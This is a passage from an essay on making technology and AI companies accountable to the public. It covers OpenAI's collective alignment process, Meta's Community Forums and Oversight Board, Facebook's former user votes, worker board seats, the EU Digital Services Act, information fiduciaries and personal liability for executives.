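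OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and its internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. The company says it is less likely to adopt changes to its more fundamental rules. It never asked the participants whether the final proposals reflected what they meant.

There is a reasonable case for letting the company reject some proposals, because someone who judges one persuasive political message at a time can't see what would happen if a campaign sent millions of them. But a company could use this argument to reject anything inconvenient. OpenAI published the participants' answers, so outsiders can at least compare what people asked for with what they got.

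OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, still lists collective alignment among the ways to "help keep humanity in control" of AI. The process may be too limited to do that, because OpenAI picks the prompts and makes the final decision.

### Meta's forums

Meta's Community Forums give people more time to think. Participants answer a survey, study briefing materials, talk in groups of 8 to 10, question experts and then take the survey again. Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab helps run the forums and publishes the results. Broxmeyer (2024), a governance director at Meta, wrote in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* that publishing the results lets other companies and governments benefit too.

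A common objection to public input is that most people know too little about AI. This objection applies much less to people who have studied the subject and questioned experts than to people answering a quick poll.

In November 2025, Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash took part in a joint forum on AI agents with 503 people from the United States and India. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, participants were wary of using agents for medical or financial tasks, but more open to it if the user had to approve the final step. They also wanted agents to ask users about cultural norms instead of assuming them. More companies have joined the 2026 forum. The Collective Intelligence Project runs its own consultations, and its *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* describes how findings from more than 1,000 participants fed into the joint forum.

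Another forum brought together 550 people from the same two countries to discuss AI wearables, such as smart glasses, which can record people who don't own them. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Deliberative Democracy Lab Releases Findings on Public Attitudes Toward AI Wearables* reports strong support in both countries for letting users control when a device collects data. For public places, Americans preferred to leave the rules to individuals, while Indians slightly preferred to leave them to government. A representative sample includes bystanders as well as customers, which is an advantage over usage data.

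Meta chooses the topics for its forums. It looks for questions that affect "an entire governance category, not just a single product", so the cosmetic-surgery filters would probably not have qualified. In October 2023, Meta held its first forum on generative AI, which asked 1,545 people in four countries what principles should guide how AI interacts with users. About five months later, two employees discussed Mark Zuckerberg's reported refusal of parental controls for AI companions. None of the guiding questions that Meta lists for its AI forums mentions children.

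Meta names only one product change in its overview, a speech-detection tool for its virtual worlds called "mute assist", which came out of a forum on virtual reality. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* lists findings but no product changes. Some may follow, since forums often deal with products still in development.

The best evidence that a consultation is more than publicity is that the company gave up something it wanted because of it. A principle about disability, some revised wording in the Model Spec and a mute tool are all improvements, but none seems to have required a company to give up much. A company could make consultation more meaningful by stating beforehand which decision it will affect, then publicly explaining why it rejected any of the advice.

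### The people a sample misses

A random sample can represent a country fairly well and still contain nobody whom the product has seriously harmed. If 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, as OpenAI estimated, the chance that a random sample of 1,000 users includes none of them is

0.9993¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.50

Some researchers also deliberately exclude affected people. Huang and colleagues screened out anyone unfamiliar with generative AI because a pilot without the filter had produced poor data, but people who have never heard of a chatbot can still lose their jobs to one. A company that wants to hear from the people it harms has to seek them out, for example through hospitals, schools or unions, and should not treat their views as an estimate of public opinion.

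### A court for posts

Meta's Oversight Board can overrule the company, but only within narrow limits. In 2018 Zuckerberg suggested a structure "almost like a Supreme Court" for Facebook, according to Lawfare's *General Documents*. The letter accompanying the board's charter (Facebook, 2019) commits the company to implementing the board's content decisions and "taking action" on its policy advice.

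Users can appeal to Meta's Oversight Board when Meta removes their post or leaves up someone else's, and Meta can also refer difficult cases. The board decides whether the company followed its own policies, values and human rights commitments. Meta must carry out the decision unless that would break the law. Users don't choose the board's members, who are mostly lawyers, academics, journalists and former politicians.

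Meta can ignore the board's wider recommendations. Meta says in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it has committed to implementing, or exploring whether it can implement, 80% of the 326 recommendations it had answered by the end of 2025. That figure includes ideas Meta may explore and then drop. Some of the board's advice has had measurable effects. Turner (2026) reports in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* that, after guidance from the board, Meta gave users clearer notices when it removed content because of a government report. Over one year, notification rates rose by 9% on Facebook and 16% on Instagram.

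The board has no binding power over ranking or product design. It can order Meta to restore a post, but it can't make the feed show that post or change how many points an angry comment earns in the ranking. In 2021, while reviewing Donald Trump's suspension from Facebook, the board asked how the news feed had affected the visibility of his posts, and Facebook declined to answer. The board can't stop Meta from rewriting its policies either. In January 2025 Meta announced the end of its American fact-checking programme and looser rules on hateful conduct, and the board later complained that Meta had acted hastily.

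The board's work has expanded with Meta's cooperation, but the board still can't order changes to a product. In late 2025 the board agreed to review how Meta disables accounts and to advise on the worldwide expansion of Community Notes, a feature that lets users add context to posts.

The board's weakness is a lack of power more than a lack of independence. Meta funds it, but the evidence suggests that its members are not timid. In September 2026 the board called Meta's rules for AI deepfakes inadequate, as Bell (2026) reports in *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes are 'consistently and fundamentally inadequate'*. The members have also admitted to frustrations with their work, according to Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work*.

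The board now wants to work on AI beyond Meta. In July 2026 it warned that leading models might be restricting free expression (Bell, 2026, *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*). In October it wrote an open letter to AI companies, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (Oversight Board, 2026).

Judging individual cases would be harder with chatbots than with social media. Other people can usually see a post and complain about it, but often only the user sees a chatbot's reply. Someone whose delusions a chatbot has reinforced is unlikely to appeal. An AI board would need the power to order changes to the model and access to large samples of conversations, with users' privacy protected.

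### When Facebook held elections

Facebook once let users vote on its rules, as Engelmann, Grossklags and Papakyriakopoulos describe in *A Democracy called Facebook?*. In February 2009 it changed its terms so that it could keep using people's information after they left. Users protested, and Facebook withdrew the change and promised them a role in future changes. If a proposal attracted 7,000 comments, users could vote on it, but the result was binding only if 30% of active users took part. Two of the 11 proposals that needed comments reached a vote. Facebook also held a vote on the new system itself, without requiring comments first.

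| Vote | Turnout | Result | What Facebook did |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | 0.32% | 74% for the new terms | Adopted them |
| June 2012 | 0.04% | 87% against the changes | Adopted them anyway |
| December 2012 | 0.06% | 88% against the changes | Adopted them anyway and ended voting |

Facebook's final user vote, in 2012, included a proposal to abolish voting. Of 668,872 voters, 589,141 wanted to keep the existing rules, according to *Our Site Governance Vote* by Schrage (2012), a Facebook vice president. The result would have been binding only if 30% of active users had voted. Facebook had about 1.06 billion active users, so this required 318 million voters, about 475 times as many as took part. After the first vote, the company had said it would lower the threshold, according to ITPro's *Facebook vote confirms new terms despite low turnout*, but it had not done so by 2012.

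Facebook had some reason to distrust the results. People who take the trouble to vote on terms of service are not typical users, and many commenters misunderstood what they were opposing. Some posted copyright declarations that had no legal effect. The choice was also hard to understand. In 2009 it took about an hour to work out how the old and new documents differed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Facebook governance vote is a homework assignment no one did* (2009). Few people will spend that long on a vote that almost certainly won't count.

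But Facebook was partly responsible for the low turnout. It knew its messages could get people to vote, because they had raised turnout in the 2010 congressional elections in an experiment on 61 million users. Schrage wrote that the company had publicised the final vote by e-mail and in news feeds, but Engelmann and colleagues found that some users discovered the notice in a spam or "other messages" folder after voting had closed. Facebook had also cut the comment period for some proposals from 30 days to 7 or 14.

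The turnout rule was badly designed because supporters of a change could help it pass by not voting. Suppose a site has 100 users, of whom 27 oppose a change and 5 support it. If all 32 vote, turnout passes 30% and the change fails. If the 5 supporters abstain, turnout is 27% and the company can go ahead. The company also benefits from low turnout, and it controls how the vote is publicized. A rule that kept the old terms in force unless enough people approved the new ones would have given Facebook a reason to get people voting.

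Researchers called Facebook's 2009 vote "democracy theatre". A better version might combine the vote with Meta's forums. A random sample of people would get the time and information to study a proposal, and their vote would be binding. The sample could include people without accounts, who could not vote in Facebook's elections.

### Seats on the board of directors

Directors choose the chief executive and approve strategy, so a board seat offers much more influence than a vote on the terms of service. The best evidence on giving seats to affected people concerns workers. Germany used to reserve a third of the supervisory board seats at most stock corporations for workers, but it dropped this rule for smaller companies founded after August 1994. In *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021), Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining compared companies founded just before and just after the change.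 Those with worker directors invested more in buildings and equipment and outsourced less. They didn't share more of their profits with workers through wages, and having worker directors had no clear effect on profitability.

Jäger, Schoefer and Shakked Noy reviewed the wider evidence in *What Does Codetermination Do?* (2022) and found that worker representation had either no effect or small positive effects. This counts against both the fear that worker directors ruin companies and the hope that they transform them. The effects may be small partly because the laws give workers little authority. Where workers hold a third of the seats, the other directors can outvote them by voting together. At Germany's largest companies, workers hold half the seats, but shareholders can choose the chair, who breaks ties.

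Worker directors may matter more for the information they bring. In *Voice at Work* (2021), Jarkko Harju, Jäger and Schoefer studied worker representation in Finland. Their interviews and surveys suggested that it helped companies share information but did little to increase workers' power. That could be valuable to a chief executive surrounded by yes-men, because a director elected by workers doesn't owe the seat to the chief executive. But workers can't represent everyone else. When OpenAI's staff threatened to leave in 2023, many of them had a financial stake in the company's survival.

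There is less experience with directors chosen by users. The Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, lets its volunteer community select some of its trustees, but ordinary readers have no vote. In 2017 Twitter's shareholders voted on a proposal for the company to study selling itself to its users as a cooperative, and only about 5% of the votes were in favour.

Any election among a billion accounts would suffer from low turnout, as Facebook's votes did, and from fake accounts. A randomly chosen panel could appoint the user director instead. At Meta, the law would have to guarantee the seat, since Zuckerberg could otherwise use his voting majority to take it away. One user director would usually lose a vote against the rest of the board, but could still ask to see the company's research, put objections in the minutes and resign in public.

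### Duties that don't depend on goodwill

The law can bind a company in a way that a director it can outvote or a forum it can ignore cannot. It can also protect people who have no account with the company. In Anthropic's survey, 71% of Americans wanted government involved in developing and regulating AI.

The European Union's Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies must assess the risks of their services every year, and before launching features likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The assessment must cover ranking systems and product design, which the Oversight Board has no authority over, as well as harms to children, elections, and physical and mental wellbeing. The companies must then reduce the risks they find. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover, which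 for Meta would be about $12 billion, roughly seven times the yearly cost of its settlement with the American states.

In February 2026 the European Commission reached the preliminary view that TikTok's addictive design, including endless scrolling and automatic playback, broke the law. This directly challenged a platform's objective, which no consultation or vote described here has done.

The Act still relies heavily on the companies, which write their own risk assessments and pay for the audits. Auditors therefore have the same reason to please their clients as those who measured pollution in Gujarat. The preamble says companies should involve users, affected groups and independent experts where appropriate, but gives them no power to block anything. The Act gives users, but not non-users, the right to seek compensation for a breach.

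Abiri would go further and have public institutions decide the principles that govern AI models. Abiri argues that publishing a constitution makes a company transparent but not accountable to the people it affects. This is persuasive for decisions that affect everyone, but governments don't always side with the public either. In February 2026 the US Department of Defense demanded to be able to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Abiri concludes that legislatures and treaties should settle such questions, and the episode is also a reason not to leave them to whichever officials are in charge.

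Another proposal is that companies that collect personal data should owe their users duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty. In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), the law professor Jack Balkin called such companies *information fiduciaries* and compared them to doctors and lawyers, who know their clients' secrets and must not use them against the clients. A chatbot company that used a lonely person's confessions to keep them talking would probably break the duty of loyalty.

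Lina Khan and David Pozen replied in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019) that directors already owe loyalty to shareholders, who profit when the company holds users' attention and sells it to advertisers. They also feared the proposal would make dominant platforms look trustworthy and distract lawmakers from reducing the platforms' power.

Balkin has a good answer to the point about shareholders. Directors have no duty to break the law for profit, so a legal duty to users would come first. What loyalty would require of a company that makes its money from advertising is less clear. If courts still let it maximise the time people spend on its app, the duty would achieve little. If they didn't, they would ban a common business model, which a legislature could do more clearly. The duty also protects only the people whose data a company holds, so it would not help a family living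 beside a data centre.

### Should executives be personally liable?

When Anthropic asked Americans what would best ensure that AI benefits humanity, 47% included holding AI companies legally liable for harm in their top three choices, more than chose any other option. But when a company pays damages, its shareholders bear most of the cost, whereas personal liability would fall on the people who made the decision.

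Under Britain's Online Safety Act 2023, managers can be prosecuted if, through their consent or neglect, their company disobeys certain orders from the regulator about children's safety. In the United States, Senator Elizabeth Warren proposed the Corporate Executive Accountability Act in 2019, but it didn't pass. The bill would have made it a crime for executives of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue to negligently allow legal violations that affect the health, safety, finances or personal data of at least 1% of the population of the country or any state.

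If prosecutors must prove that an executive knew about the danger, executives are safer when nobody tells them anything, and they have a new reason to surround themselves with yes-men. American food and drug law avoids this problem. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a warehouse, though he had left sanitation to subordinates. It was enough that he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and failed to do so.

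The same rule could be unfair to a technology executive whose staff had run sensible tests that missed the harm. It might also make executives so cautious that they hold back useful products. And it would apply only to conduct that breaks another law, so it might not have covered a refusal to give parents a way to turn off a chatbot.

A defence for executives who took reasonable steps to discover the danger would deal with the unfairness. It would also give executives a selfish reason to look for bad news, since a record of unwelcome test results, staff objections and complaints from affected people, with a serious reply to each, could help keep an executive out of prison.
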